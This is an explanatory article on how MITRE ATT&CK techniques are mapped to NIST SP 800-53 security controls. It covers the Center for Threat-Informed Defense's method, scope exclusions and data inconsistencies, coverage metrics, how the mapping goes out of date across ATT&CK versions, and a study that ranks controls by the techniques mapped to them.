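# Mapping ATT&CK techniques to security control catalogs such as NIST SP 800-53

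## What ATT&CK, security control catalogs and mappings are

ATT&CK is a public catalog of what attackers do to computer systems, from the first break-in to the theft or destruction of data. MITRE, a US nonprofit that runs research centers for the federal government, maintains it. A security control catalog lists safeguards that an organization can put in place, each worded as a requirement. The best known is Special Publication 800-53 (SP 800-53) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A mapping is a table that links the two, so that someone who knows which attacks to expect can look up the relevant safeguards, or start with a safeguard and look up the relevant attacks.

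### ATT&CK

MITRE (2026) calls ATT&CK a knowledge base "grounded in real-world observations". Most entries list named groups or malicious programs that have been observed doing what the entry describes. ATT&CK has separate parts for phones, industrial control systems and ordinary corporate systems. Mappings to SP 800-53 use the corporate part, Enterprise ATT&CK.

The top level of Enterprise ATT&CK consists of tactics, which are the attacker's goals at each stage, such as credential access (getting hold of passwords and keys) or exfiltration (getting data out). Each tactic contains techniques, which are ways of reaching that goal, and many techniques divide further into sub-techniques. Version 20 came out on October 13, 2026. Its release notes, MITRE's *Updates* (2026), list 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. Two years earlier, MITRE's *Updates* (2024) listed 203 techniques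 and 453 sub-techniques, so a published mapping gradually goes out of date as ATT&CK changes.

Take one technique, Brute Force, which has the number T1110 and belongs to credential access. MITRE's *Brute Force* (2017) defines it as systematic guessing when the attacker doesn't know the password. It has four sub-techniques:

- Password Guessing (T1110.001) tries many passwords against an account.
- Password Cracking (T1110.002) works on stolen password hashes, the scrambled form in which systems store passwords. The attacker does this offline, on a separate machine.
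- Password Spraying (T1110.003) tries one or a few common passwords against a great many accounts.
- Credential Stuffing (T1110.004) replays usernames and passwords that leaked from some other site.

MITRE gives 25 examples of groups, campaigns and tools that have used the brute force technique. In the 2016 attack on Ukraine's power grid, Sandworm Team ran a script that tried to log in to multiple machines. More recently, ShinyHunters, an extortion group, has used brute force against VPNs and firewalls.

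Enterprise ATT&CK also gives defenders 44 mitigations, which it links to its techniques. Brute Force has four: Account Use Policies, Multi-factor Authentication, Password Policies and User Account Management. The mitigations are broad, and *Account Use Policies* alone covers account lockout, limits on login hours, inactivity timeouts, password aging and the expiry of old accounts. This advice is useful to an engineer, who learns, for instance, that locking an account for 15 minutes after three to five failed logins is a reasonable setting. It is less useful than a control catalog to an auditor, who has to decide whether a company has done a particular thing.

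### SP 800-53

The current edition of SP 800-53 is Revision 5, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). NIST last amended it in August 2025, adding one control and two enhancements. It sorts its controls into 20 families, each with a two-letter code, such as AC for access control, IR for incident response and PE for physical and environmental protection. Its scope is much wider than ATT&CK's. It includes controls on staff training, supplier contracts and backup power, and many of its controls were not written with a particular attacker in mind.

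A family contains base controls and control enhancements. An enhancement adds to its base control or strengthens it, and an organization that selects the enhancement must also implement the base control. Control numbers reflect only the order in which controls entered the catalog (NIST, 2020), so AC-2's lower number doesn't make it more important than AC-20.

AC-7, Unsuccessful Logon Attempts, is the control that most obviously addresses the Brute Force technique. It requires the organization to limit a user's consecutive failed logons within a given period. When someone exceeds the limit, the system must automatically take one or more actions chosen by the organization: lock the account for a while, lock it until an administrator releases it, delay the next logon prompt, notify an administrator, or do something else. The enhancements cover special cases. For example, AC-7(2) requires wiping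 a mobile device after too many failures, and AC-7(3) limits the number of biometric attempts.

NIST leaves the limit blank for each organization to fill in, and calls such blanks organization-defined parameters. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *AC-7 Unsuccessful Login Attempts* sets the limit at ten. The US Defense Department allows privileged users three attempts and then requires an administrator to unlock the account, according to myctrl.tools, an unofficial online copy of the catalog. Assessors test a system against the control with the organization's own numbers filled in. Two organizations can therefore both truthfully report that they have AC-7 while allowing an attacker quite different numbers of attempts, and the wording of AC-7 alone would permit a limit of 500. A mapping has to link a technique to the control with its blanks still empty, which is a weakness of every mapping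 to SP 800-53 that better research into the attacks can't fix.

### Baselines, tailoring and overlays

Few organizations need the whole catalog. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53B, 2020) defines three security baselines, Low, Moderate and High, which are sets of controls to start from. To choose one, an organization rates how much harm would follow if its system lost confidentiality, integrity or availability, then uses the highest of the three ratings. A system that rates low on confidentiality and availability but moderate on integrity gets the Moderate baseline.

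myctrl.tools lists 149 controls and enhancements from *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5* in the Low baseline and 370 in High. AC-7 is in all three baselines, but none of its enhancements is in any of them. AC-6, Least Privilege, which requires that users and programs get only the access they need, is in Moderate and High. AC-10, which limits how many sessions an account can have open at once, is only in High. US federal agencies must start from these baselines for most of their systems, while other organizations can choose whether to use them.

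According to the announcement of the draft, NIST (2020), the baselines are based on a 2017 review across government agencies and on threat and attack data collected since. NIST did not derive them technique by technique. The baselines also rest on assumptions that exclude insider threats and advanced persistent threats, which are skilled, well-funded attackers who stay inside a network for a long time. NIST expects an organization facing either threat to need further controls from the catalog, even if it already uses the High baseline.

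Adding those controls is part of tailoring, or adjusting a baseline to one system. Tailoring also includes setting the values that controls leave blank, dropping controls that don't apply and substituting others that give comparable protection. For example, a small organization without enough staff to separate duties might audit more often instead. NIST wants a written reason for each control that an organization removes. An overlay is a published, reusable set of such adjustments for a whole type of system, technology or threat. NIST has one for industrial control systems and suggests creating others for advanced persistent threats and insiders.

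Tailoring therefore calls for information about threats. SP 800-53B has no procedure for getting from a particular threat to a particular control, but mappings provide a way to do this.

### What a mapping looks like and who wants one

A mapping can be laid out as a table with techniques as rows and controls as columns, in which publishers mark a cell if they judge the control relevant to the technique. Most cells would be empty, so publishers usually list the marked pairs instead. The most widely used lists come from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which works with companies and other nonprofits. Its first mapping between ATT&CK and SP 800-53 had more than 6,300 pairs, by MITRE's count. Other catalogs have similar mappings, including the CIS Controls, a shorter list of defensive actions.

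For example, an older version of the list, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-7*, links the control to 16 techniques and sub-techniques and labels each pair with one word, "Protects". The 16 include Brute Force, all four of its sub-techniques, and others that involve logging in, such as the abuse of cloud accounts and of Remote Desktop Protocol, a Microsoft system for operating a computer remotely. Some are harder to explain, like Data from Cloud Storage Object.

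People want these tables because analysts who study intrusions record them by technique, while auditors work control by control. NIST observes that assessments have traditionally produced a pass or a fail for each control, and Tenable's *Unsuccessful Logon Attempts*, part of a security vendor's library of automated checks, lists dozens of Windows lockout settings under AC-7. Budgets tend to follow the audit, since a manager can ask for money to fix a failed control. Suppose a company learns that a certain group is breaking into similar companies by password spraying. With a mapping, its staff can look up that technique, T1110.003, and check whether the company has the controls listed for it, instead of working out by hand which of several hundred controls matter. A manager who proposes to drop a control can also use the table to see which techniques would lose a mapped control.

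### Four things an entry could mean

How much a mapping table helps depends on what a mark in it means. A mark could mean at least four things, which differ a lot in strength: the control is relevant to the technique, partly effective against it, sufficient alone, or necessary.

Relevance requires only that a control and a technique concern the same thing. AC-7 and Password Cracking both concern passwords, and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's list pairs them. But AC-7's lockout counts failed logons, and someone who cracks a stolen hash offline doesn't try to log on until the password is known, so there are no failures to count. MITRE's own Account Use Policies links lockout to the other three sub-techniques of Brute Force but not to Password Cracking. In the Center's *T1110 Brute Force Mappings*, which puts the entries for several catalogs and products side by side, a comment on a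 Microsoft alerting tool also excludes Password Cracking because it happens offline.

AC-7 is partly effective against Password Guessing. If an account locks for 15 minutes after five failures, an attacker gets at most 480 guesses a day at it and would need about 57 years to try ten million passwords. But an attacker who sprays one common password across 10,000 accounts makes 10,000 guesses without locking any of them. The Center's list uses "Protects" for both cases.

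Hardly any control is sufficient alone against a technique, though a hurried reader may take a mark to mean that it is. A company with AC-7, for example, can't treat Brute Force as fully addressed. MITRE lists four mitigations for this technique, and an attacker will guess a weak enough password within the first five attempts, whatever the lockout setting. NIST says in SP 800-53B that meeting a security requirement seldom depends on a single control and usually takes a set that reinforce one another.

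A company can also be protected from the attack without AC-7. If it replaces passwords with hardware keys, a brute-force attacker has nothing to guess, and a lockout is of little use. NIST recognizes that on some systems locking people out would do more harm than good, and suggests other measures, such as a CAPTCHA or accepting logons only from specified network addresses.

Some later mappings score each entry, which at least separates weak protection from strong. Because the same word covers guessing, spraying and cracking, relevance is the only one of the four readings that holds for all three, so it is the safe one to assume. NIST similarly warns users of its own tables linking SP 800-53 to other standards not to assume that linked items are equivalent, and concedes that the analysis behind the links "can be subjective".

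### Coverage

Mappings also provide a measure called coverage, which is the fraction of techniques in a given set that have at least one control from a chosen set mapped to them. The table below uses real entries from the Center's older list for three controls and four techniques (two of them strictly sub-techniques). AC-11, Device Lock, locks the screen of an unattended machine, and AC-12, Session Termination, ends a user's session under conditions that the organization sets.

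| Technique | AC-7 Unsuccessful Logon Attempts | AC-11 Device Lock | AC-12 Session Termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute Force (T1110) | mapped | | |
| Remote Desktop Protocol (T1021.001) | mapped | mapped | mapped |
| RDP Hijacking (T1563.002) | | mapped | mapped |
| Steal Application Access Token (T1528) | | | |

Three of the four rows have a mark, so coverage is 75 percent. Removing AC-12 would leave coverage at 75 percent, because AC-11 covers the same two rows and each row counts only once, however many marks it has. AC-12 may well be worth having anyway, as a second safeguard against the hijacking of remote sessions when the first one fails.

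The Center's list maps AC-10, which limits simultaneous sessions, to Steal Application Access Token, the theft of the digital tokens that let a program act on a user's behalf. Adding AC-10 therefore raises coverage to 100 percent, even though a session limit doesn't prevent token theft and at best makes a stolen token harder to use.

Coverage also gives a technique that attackers use every day the same weight as one they hardly ever use. It depends, too, on whether sub-techniques get their own rows, so Brute Force can count as one row or five. With five rows, AC-7 alone covers all five according to the Center's list, but only four according to MITRE's own links between lockout and Brute Force.

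## MITRE's mapping from ATT&CK to NIST SP 800-53

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense released its mapping between ATT&CK and SP 800-53 in December 2020. According to MITRE, three of the Center's member organizations took part: AttackIQ, a security testing company; the Center for Internet Security, which publishes the CIS Controls; and the bank JPMorgan Chase. Analysts read both catalogs and judged which entries belong together, without running attacks on test systems. The Center published its method and scope rules along with the data, so readers can check the data against the rules. The data mostly follow them, with one large exception.

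### From a technique to a control

The analysts didn't go straight from techniques to controls. ATT&CK already links its techniques to its mitigations, and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense used those links as a bridge. Its method has four steps, which it illustrates with the theft of stored passwords:

1. The analyst picks a mitigation and works out what it should prevent. In the example this is Credential Access Protection (M1043), a broad class of measures that keep attackers away from stored credentials.
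2. The analyst goes through the techniques and sub-techniques that ATT&CK links to that mitigation, one by one, because they may call for different controls. One of them is OS Credential Dumping (T1003), in which an attacker extracts passwords or password hashes from the operating system. Its sub-technique LSASS Memory (T1003.001) is a way to do this on Windows, where a process called LSASS handles logons and keeps credentials in memory.
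3. With the mitigation and the technique in mind, the analyst reads through SP 800-53. A control becomes a candidate if it fits the intent of the mitigation and is relevant to the technique.
4. The analyst checks the candidates against the scope rules and records those that remain, as pairs of a control and a technique.

In the example, the technique and its sub-technique map to the same six controls: AC-3 (Access Enforcement), AC-4 (Information Flow Enforcement), CM-2 (Baseline Configuration), CM-6 (Configuration Settings), RA-5 (Vulnerability Scanning) and SI-4 (System Monitoring).

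The Center defines a mapped pair as one in which the control "may prevent successful execution" of the technique. The third step tests only for fit and relevance, which sounds weaker than that definition, and no step tests how often the control works. A control is also either mapped or not mapped, with no degrees in between. For example, RA-5 and AC-3 are both mapped to reading LSASS memory, although AC-3, which governs who may access what, bears on the attack much more directly. An attacker who already has administrator rights on a Windows machine doesn't need an unpatched flaw to read that memory. An RA-5 scan might reveal that the machine's built-in protection for LSASS is off, but somebody then has to turn it on.

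The Center hasn't always interpreted the mapping this cautiously. Its *Mappings Use Cases* tells readers to use the mapped controls to determine which mitigation strategies are "most effective" against an attacker's techniques, but the mapping's yes-or-no entries don't show how effective each control is.

The six controls in the example are also a simplification. In its data for ATT&CK v14.1, the Center maps OS Credential Dumping to 22 controls, including five of those six but not RA-5. The Center doesn't say whether its analysts changed their minds about RA-5 or the example never matched the data.

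### Why related techniques get the same controls

ATT&CK v20 has 706 techniques and sub-techniques and 44 mitigations. Even if each technique or sub-technique had only one mitigation, each mitigation would cover 16 of them on average, and many have several. The method therefore inevitably loses some detail, despite the instruction to consider every technique separately.

The v14.1 data show how much. Data Obfuscation (T1001) is the disguising of traffic between an attacker and the machines under the attacker's control. Its three sub-techniques are padding the traffic with junk data, hiding it inside other files such as images, and making it look like an ordinary protocol. All four entries have the same seven controls:

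- AC-4, Information Flow Enforcement
- CA-7, Continuous Monitoring
- CM-2, Baseline Configuration
- CM-6, Configuration Settings
- SC-7, Boundary Protection
- SI-3, Malicious Code Protection
- SI-4, System Monitoring

Two exfiltration techniques, Scheduled Transfer and Data Transfer Size Limits, also map to exactly these seven controls. Fallback Channels, in which an attacker switches to a second means of communication when the first fails, maps to the seven plus CM-7 (Least Functionality). Presumably all of them were mapped through the same mitigation, which covers inspecting and blocking network traffic.

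A defender would want to distinguish some of these techniques. For example, the mapping lists the same controls for Scheduled Transfer and Data Transfer Size Limits. An alarm for unusually large uploads might well catch an attacker who sends out a day's worth of stolen data every night (Scheduled Transfer), but it would miss one who cuts the data into pieces small enough to stay below the alarm's threshold (Data Transfer Size Limits).

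Similarly, OS Credential Dumping and at least five of its sub-techniques share 14 controls. Two of the five have no other controls, although one concerns secrets that Windows stores and the other concerns two password files on Linux. Another of the five is DCSync, in which the attacker's machine poses as a domain controller, a server that manages logons on a Windows network, and asks a real domain controller for its password data. The 14 shared controls include SC-39, Process Isolation, which keeps programs on a machine out of each other's memory. It is hard to see how this would stop a properly formatted request that arrives over the network.

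Conversely, closely related techniques sometimes get entirely different controls. ATT&CK describes five ways to make a program start automatically by abusing the scripts that run when a computer boots or a user logs on. Four of them have the same seven controls. The fifth, for Windows logon scripts, has only AC-17 (Remote Access) and CM-7, neither of which is among the seven. This is probably because an attacker sets the Windows script in the registry, the system's settings database, while the others mostly involve files, so the analysts would have started from a different ATT&CK mitigation. That doesn't explain why a company should limit remote access to prevent this technique but not the other four.

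The four Data Obfuscation entries and the two exfiltration techniques make up six rows and 42 pairs in the data, but they are closer to a single judgment copied six times. A company that adopts any one of the seven controls adds all six rows to its coverage figure.

### What the Center left out

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 Mapping Scope* contains six general decisions. They narrow the mapping a good deal.

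The mapping includes technical and operational controls but omits management controls, which concern an organization's own policies and procedures and don't correspond to anything in ATT&CK. It also covers only technical measures on a system, such as blocking USB devices or backing up data. This excludes measures such as putting the system in a locked room or writing a backup policy.

The mapping also excludes controls that only monitor. The Center's example is IR-5, Incident Monitoring, which detects an incident but doesn't prevent one. The Center disregards the possibility that monitoring deters attackers. The mapping includes vulnerability scanning because its findings lead people to patch or remove vulnerable software before an attacker exploits it. (The scope document calls the scanning control RA-4, but the data correctly lists it as RA-5.)

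The mapping covers only base controls and has no separate entries for control enhancements. It leaves out the techniques that ATT&CK had only just added in October 2020 for attacking network devices such as routers and switches. It also leaves out the techniques that attackers use before they get in, which fall under the tactics Reconnaissance and Resource Development. ATT&CK itself offers little against these beyond a catch-all mitigation called Pre-compromise.

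Finally, the Center excluded nine of the 20 control families entirely:

| Family left out | The Center's reason |
|---|---|
| AT, Awareness and Training | General training, not a mitigation of a specific threat |
| AU, Audit and Accountability | Detects successful attacks instead of mitigating them |
| IR, Incident Response | Detects incidents instead of mitigating threats |
| MA, Maintenance | Procedural and not specific to a threat |
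| PE, Physical and Environmental Protection | Concerns physical space |
| PL, Planning | High-level plans, not specific to a threat |
| PM, Program Management | Requirements for the whole organization's security program |
| PS, Personnel Security | Procedures for managing individuals |
| PT, Personally Identifiable Information Processing and Transparency | Procedural |

Most of these reasons are sensible for a first mapping. The reason for excluding Incident Response fits IR-5 but not the whole family. IR-4, Incident Handling, requires an organization to be able to contain an attack and remove the attacker, which can stop a theft partway through. Excluding training is awkward too, because the method starts from ATT&CK's mitigations, and this rule leaves out the controls for one of them, User Training, which ATT&CK recommends as a defense against phishing.

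The restriction to base controls is probably the mapping's biggest drawback for users. ATT&CK recommends multi-factor authentication against Brute Force, and SP 800-53 requires it in two enhancements, IA-2(1) and IA-2(2). The base control, IA-2, only requires an organization to identify and authenticate its users, which it can do with passwords alone. Someone who relies on the mapping will find IA-2 at most. Similarly, the mapping lists SC-7, Boundary Protection, for Scheduled Transfer but not its enhancement SC-7(10), Prevent Exfiltration.

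Exclusion from the mapping does not mean that a control is useless. A manager who cut every control without a mapped technique would lose the audit logs, the incident response team and the locks on the server room. Monitoring under SI-4, one of the controls that the Center maps most often, would then have few logs to analyze.

### Where the data depart from the rules

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense gives IR-5 as an example of a control that doesn't belong in the mapping, yet its data for ATT&CK v12.1 include the control. The Center's *NIST 800-53 Incident Response Capability Group* lists a single pair, which links IR-5 to Email Hiding Rules (T1564.008). In this technique, an attacker who controls someone's mailbox sets up a rule that moves or deletes certain messages, such as security warnings, so that the owner never sees them. Similarly, the older data for v8.2 include two pairs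 for a Planning control, although the Center excludes the Planning family.

These are three pairs out of thousands, and neither family appears in the v14.1 data. They still suggest a gap in quality control, since a simple search for the nine excluded family codes would have found all three.

SI-4 and CA-7 are more serious cases. SI-4, System Monitoring, requires an organization to monitor its systems for attacks and unauthorized connections. CA-7, Continuous Monitoring, requires an ongoing program for checking that controls still work and reporting the results. Both appear to be monitoring controls, and CA-7 also appears to be a management control. But the Center maps SI-4 to 30 of the first 31 techniques and sub-techniques in the v14.1 list, and CA-7 to 22 of them. The only one without SI-4 is the Windows logon script.

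One argument for including SI-4 is that many companies meet it with an intrusion prevention system, which blocks suspicious traffic as well as reporting it, and ATT&CK treats such systems as a mitigation. But SI-4 doesn't require blocking, so a company can satisfy it with a tool that only raises alarms. The case for including CA-7 is weaker. According to the scope document, the CA family is in scope partly because it provides controls for "monitoring and assessing security", which is hard to reconcile with the rule against monitoring on the same page.

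This greatly inflates coverage. A company whose only control was SI-4 would cover 97 percent of those 31 entries but might not block a single attack. It also distorts any ranking of controls by how many techniques they map to, because SI-4 and CA-7 will rank near the top.

Other pairs comply with the rules but are hard to justify. The Center maps SI-2, Flaw Remediation, to Software Packing (T1027.002), in which attackers compress or encrypt a malicious program so that antivirus software doesn't recognize it. Patching doesn't stop anyone from packing a file. A patched system might give the packed program less to exploit once it runs, which may be what the analysts had in mind, but the same reasoning would apply to nearly every technique that involves malicious software.

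The Center describes this kind of mapping as labor intensive, often subjective and often error prone in *Security Control Framework Mappings to ATT&CK*. *Thanks for contributing to attack-control-framework-mappings* invites outsiders to report problems or propose changes.

### How many pairs there are

The table below shows the number of pairs in each control family for the oldest and newest versions on the Center's list, v8.2 and v14.1. Both use Revision 5 of SP 800-53.

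| Control family | Pairs, v8.2 | Pairs, v14.1 | Controls with pairs, v14.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC, Access Control | 1,075 | 1,328 | 18 |
| CM, Configuration Management | 946 | 1,120 | 9 |
| SI, System and Information Integrity, with SR, Supply Chain Risk Management | 926 | 1,137 | 16 |
| SC, System and Communications Protection | 420 | 513 | 31 |
| IA, Identification and Authentication | 305 | 353 | 10 |
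| CA, Assessment, Authorization, and Monitoring | 250 | 277 | 4 |
| SA, System and Services Acquisition | 88 | 126 | 10 |
| RA, Risk Assessment | 114 | 122 | 3 |
| CP, Contingency Planning | 60 | 65 | 5 |
| MP, Media Protection | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| PL, Planning | 2 | none | none |
| Total | 4,191 | 5,047 | 107 |

In v14.1, SI accounts for 1,085 of the 1,137 pairs that the table lists for SI and SR combined. SI, AC and CM together account for 70 percent of all pairs, spread over 39 controls.

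A CM control has 124 pairs on average, compared with 17 for an SC control. CM-2 and CM-6 require an organization to define secure settings for its systems and keep to them, and nearly every attack is easier on a badly configured machine. Many SC controls are narrower. SC-41, for example, concerns disabling ports and devices, and only a few attacks depend on those. A high count therefore mostly reflects a control's broad wording and is not evidence that the control is strong.

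Both totals are well below the 6,300 pairs in the first release, which used ATT&CK v8.1. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's project page, *NIST 800-53 Controls to ATT&CK Mappings*, still gives that older number. The list for v8.2 has about a third fewer pairs, although MITRE's *Version History* describes such minor versions as corrections that typically add no new content.

Corrections to the mapping probably explain most of the gap. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Releases* lists three rounds of them. Version 1.1 removed erroneous mappings to control enhancements, which the scope rules exclude. Version 1.2 removed duplicates. Version 1.3 dealt with controls that NIST had withdrawn and removed the first control of each family, such as AC-1, because these concern policy. The Center's changelog attributes the errors in the first release to a broken regular expression, a text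 pattern that its script used to read the data. A pattern written for AC-2 can easily match AC-2(1) as well, and because the catalog has hundreds of enhancements, such a mistake could add many false pairs.

This explanation fits the facts, but it isn't certain because the Center doesn't say how many pairs each round removed. Whatever the reason, 6,300 is about a quarter too high for the v14.1 mapping.

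### How the mapping ages

MITRE releases a new major version of ATT&CK every April and October. Bergeron (2024), who leads the Center's mapping work, counted 107 techniques added and 480 modified between v9 and v16, a period of about three and a half years, in *The Best Defense is a Security Capability Mapped to ATT&CK*. Version 16 had 656 techniques and sub-techniques, so roughly one in six was new and most of the others had changed in some way. Many of those changes were probably slight, such as a reworded description, and wouldn't affect the choice of controls, but someone has to review each one to find out.

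The Center has built three tools to deal with this. Mappings Explorer is the public website for searching and downloading the mappings. It replaced an older repository, which the Center archived in April 2024. Users can start from a technique or a control, and they must choose a version of ATT&CK because the Center keeps the old versions of each mapping. Mappings Editor lets analysts create and revise mappings, which they previously did in spreadsheets. ATT&CK Sync compares any two versions of ATT&CK and lists what changed.

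The Center first used ATT&CK Sync on the SP 800-53 mapping to update it from ATT&CK v10.1 to v12.1. By its own count in *Security Control Framework Mappings to ATT&CK*, the update took 75 percent fewer labor hours than previous ones because analysts could concentrate on the mappings that changes in ATT&CK materially affected. The reduction is plausible, but it comes from one update, and the earlier updates may have involved different amounts of change.

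Revisiting only the pairs whose techniques have changed saves work, but a mistake in an unchanged technique's mappings can survive from one version to the next. The stray IR-5 entry was still in the data after this update.

Since November 2025, ATT&CK Sync has been part of Mappings Editor. *Get in Sync with ATT&CK and CTID* (Bergeron and Robbins, 2025) explains that an analyst uploads an existing mapping and picks the new version of ATT&CK. The editor then flags each pair whose technique has changed and shows whether the change is in its number, name, description or mitigations. Changes in mitigations deserve the most attention because the controls were chosen using the mitigations. A new technique has no existing pair to flag, so the analyst also has to go through the list of additions and map them from scratch.

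SP 800-53 also changes, though more slowly. In July 2021 the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2021) noted that its Revision 5 mapping used the original September 2020 text and that it had not yet evaluated an update from December 2020. The v14.1 mapping predates NIST's August 2025 amendments, which aim to make software updates and patches more secure (Edwards, *NIST Issues Updated Security & Privacy Control Catalog*, 2025).

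### Which version is the latest

In 2025, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense listed v14.1 on its website as the newest ATT&CK version for the SP 800-53 mapping. By then it had updated its mappings for Amazon's and Google's clouds to v16.1. Version 14.1 was current from October 31, 2023 to April 22, 2024, according to MITRE, and six major versions have come out since.

A mapping for v16.1 probably exists. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) is a table from March 2026 that uses the Center's SP 800-53 mapping to link ATT&CK to a different control catalog. Its file name includes "16-1", and it calls one sub-technique Protocol or Service Impersonation, which the Center's v14.1 list calls Protocol Impersonation. Little seems to have changed for the techniques discussed above, as Data Obfuscation still has seven rows and OS Credential Dumping still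 has 22. Even v16.1, from October 2024, is four major versions behind v20.

In December 2024 Bergeron announced that the Center would release new mappings every six weeks, with SP 800-53 among those due for an update. In *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function*, Sundar (2026) sets out the Center's research plans for 2026, which include updating its existing mappings to v18 and developing an AI-enabled process for doing so. AI could help a lot here, since most of the work is reading and comparing descriptions. But a new version replaced v18 in April 2026, two months after the plan came out, and brought the largest reorganization of ATT&CK in years.

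### How an outdated lookup fails

In ATT&CK v19, released on April 28, 2026, MITRE split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth, which covers hiding, and Defense Impairment, which covers breaking the defender's ability to detect activity. SCYTHE, a security company, reports that Stealth kept the old tactic's number, TA0005, while Defense Impairment received a new one, TA0112.

Some techniques also got new numbers. According to the security blog Hermes Codex, Impair Defenses (T1562) became part of a new technique, Disable or Modify Tools (T1685), which includes switching off a computer's security software. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) describes another new technique, Social Engineering (T1684), which absorbed Impersonation and Email Spoofing as sub-techniques.

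Suppose that an analyst reads a report on a recent intrusion in which the attackers turned off the victim's security software. The report uses current numbers, so it labels this T1685. The analyst searches the v14.1 mapping for T1685 and gets no results, because the number didn't exist when the Center made the mapping. Any controls for this behavior are under T1562. The search doesn't produce an error message, and an empty result looks the same whatever caused it:

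| Lookup in the v14.1 mapping | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OS Credential Dumping (T1003) | 22 controls | The Center mapped it |
| Disable or Modify Tools (T1685) | Nothing | The number is newer than the mapping |
| Active Scanning (T1595), a reconnaissance technique | Nothing | The scope rules exclude it |
| A technique for which the analysts found no suitable control | Nothing | No pair to record |

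Only the last of the three empty results means that the Center's analysts found no suitable control in the SP 800-53 families they considered. A busy analyst could easily read all three that way and conclude that no control helps.

The problem is harder to notice in an automated calculation. For example, a company might track 20 techniques and have a mapped control for each. If it updates its list of techniques to v20 and five of them have new numbers, its software will report that coverage has dropped from 100 to 75 percent, although its defenses have not changed. Software that sorts techniques by tactic can fail in the same way. MITRE's *August 2026 Enterprise Updates* (2026) lists Email Hiding Rules under Stealth, so a program that searches under Defense Evasion will no longer find it.

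A program can avoid much of this by translating old technique numbers into new ones before it searches, because MITRE marks a replaced ATT&CK entry as revoked and records its successor. This is enough when only the number changed. If MITRE merged several techniques into one or rewrote the description, someone still has to decide whether the old controls apply. Techniques added since v14.1 have no old number to translate, so an analyst has to map them by hand using the Center's four steps.

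## A study that ranked NIST controls by the techniques they are mapped to

Users of the Center's website can look up one thing at a time, such as which controls the Center has mapped to a given technique. Rahman and Williams (2022), in *An investigation of security controls and MITRE ATT&CK techniques*, used the whole mapping to work out which controls an organization that has none should adopt first. Their study is the fullest published attempt to choose SP 800-53 controls this way, but it used ATT&CK v10, which is ten major versions behind v20.

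### The data

The study combines the mapping with ATT&CK's records of which attackers have used which techniques. It covers 298 base controls, 188 techniques and 669 adversaries, of which 125 are groups and 544 are malicious programs. It gives each adversary equal weight, so a single piece of malware counts as much as a group that has broken into dozens of companies.

Rahman and Williams acknowledge that the mapping doesn't show whether a control mitigates a technique fully or partly, or whether it needs other controls to do so. They assume only that a mapped control can help an organization detect the technique, protect against it or recover from it. This is broader than the Center's definition, which is about prevention.

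The study has no separate entries for sub-techniques. It seems to count a whole technique for a control if the Center for Threat-Informed Defense mapped the control to any part of that technique. For example, the Center's *Incident Response Capability Group* for v10.1 maps IR-5 only to Email Hiding Rules, a sub-technique of Hide Artifacts. The study counts one technique for IR-5 and reports that 12 percent of adversaries use it. That figure is probably for all of Hide Artifacts, including hidden files and hidden windows, which the Center did not map to IR-5.

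### The metrics

Rahman and Williams score every control on seven metrics. Four of them matter most here:

- Technique coverage, TEC(c), is the number of techniques mapped to control c.
- Control redundancy is the average number of other controls available for those techniques. CR(c) = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) / n, where n is TEC(c) and aᵢ is the number of other controls mapped to the i-th technique. A low value means that few other controls could take over if this one failed.
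- Adversary technique coverage is the share of an adversary's techniques that have the control mapped to them, averaged over all adversaries. ATC(c) = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ) / m, where m is the number of adversaries and sⱼ is the share for the j-th.
- Mitigated risk, CMR(c), is the sum of the risk scores R(t) of all techniques t mapped to the control.

The risk score of a technique t is R(t) = L(t) × S(t), where the likelihood L(t) is the share of adversaries that use t. The severity is S(t) = C × e^(−h/8), where C is the number of tactics whose techniques adversaries combine with t. For each of those tactics, some share of t's users do not combine t with any of that tactic's techniques, and h is the average of these shares.

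The other three metrics are the share of each tactic's techniques that a control covers, the mean of those shares over all 14 tactics, and the share of adversaries that use at least one technique the control covers.

A small invented example has four techniques, each under a different tactic, and two adversaries. The first adversary uses techniques 1 and 2, and the second uses techniques 2 and 4.

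| Control | Techniques mapped to it | TEC | CR | ATC | CMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 75% | 2.38 |
| Q | 2, 3 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 1.88 |
| R | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0% | 0 |

Technique 1 has no controls besides P and technique 2 has one besides P, so P's redundancy is the average, 0.5. P covers both of the first adversary's techniques and half of the second's, for an average of 75 percent. Both adversaries use technique 2, so its likelihood is 1. They use it with two tactics, half of the adversaries with each, so C is 2, h is 0.5 and the severity is 1.88. Technique 1 has a likelihood of 0.5 and a severity of 1, so P's mitigated risk is 1 × 1.88 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.38.

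Because h lies between 0 and 1, the exponential factor lies between 0.88 and 1. Severity is therefore little more than a count of tactics, and it doesn't measure damage. Wiping a company's servers could easily have a lower severity score than listing the programs that run on them.

In the published results even the count of tactics has little effect. Rahman and Williams give both the risk score and the share of users for four common techniques, and in each case the risk is about 94 percent of the share. System Information Discovery, for instance, has a risk of 0.40, and 42 percent of adversaries use it. The authors presumably rescaled severity, since the formula as printed would give much higher scores. For common techniques, then, risk is nearly the same thing as frequency. (Their mean risk of 0.62 is also higher than their maximum of 0.52, so it is probably a misprint for 0.06.)

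### The results

Only 101 of the 298 controls have any technique mapped to them, and half of those have six or fewer. SI-4 (System Monitoring) has the most, with 120, or 64 percent of all techniques in the study. CM-6 follows with 111, CM-2 with 97 and AC-3 with 91.

Of the 188 techniques, 53 have no mapped control. Discovery, the tactic in which attackers who have broken in learn about the system and the network around it, accounts for 19 of these, out of its 29 techniques. The 19 include looking through files and directories, which 36 percent of adversaries do, and listing running programs, which 31 percent do. On average, 27 percent of an adversary's techniques have no mapped control.

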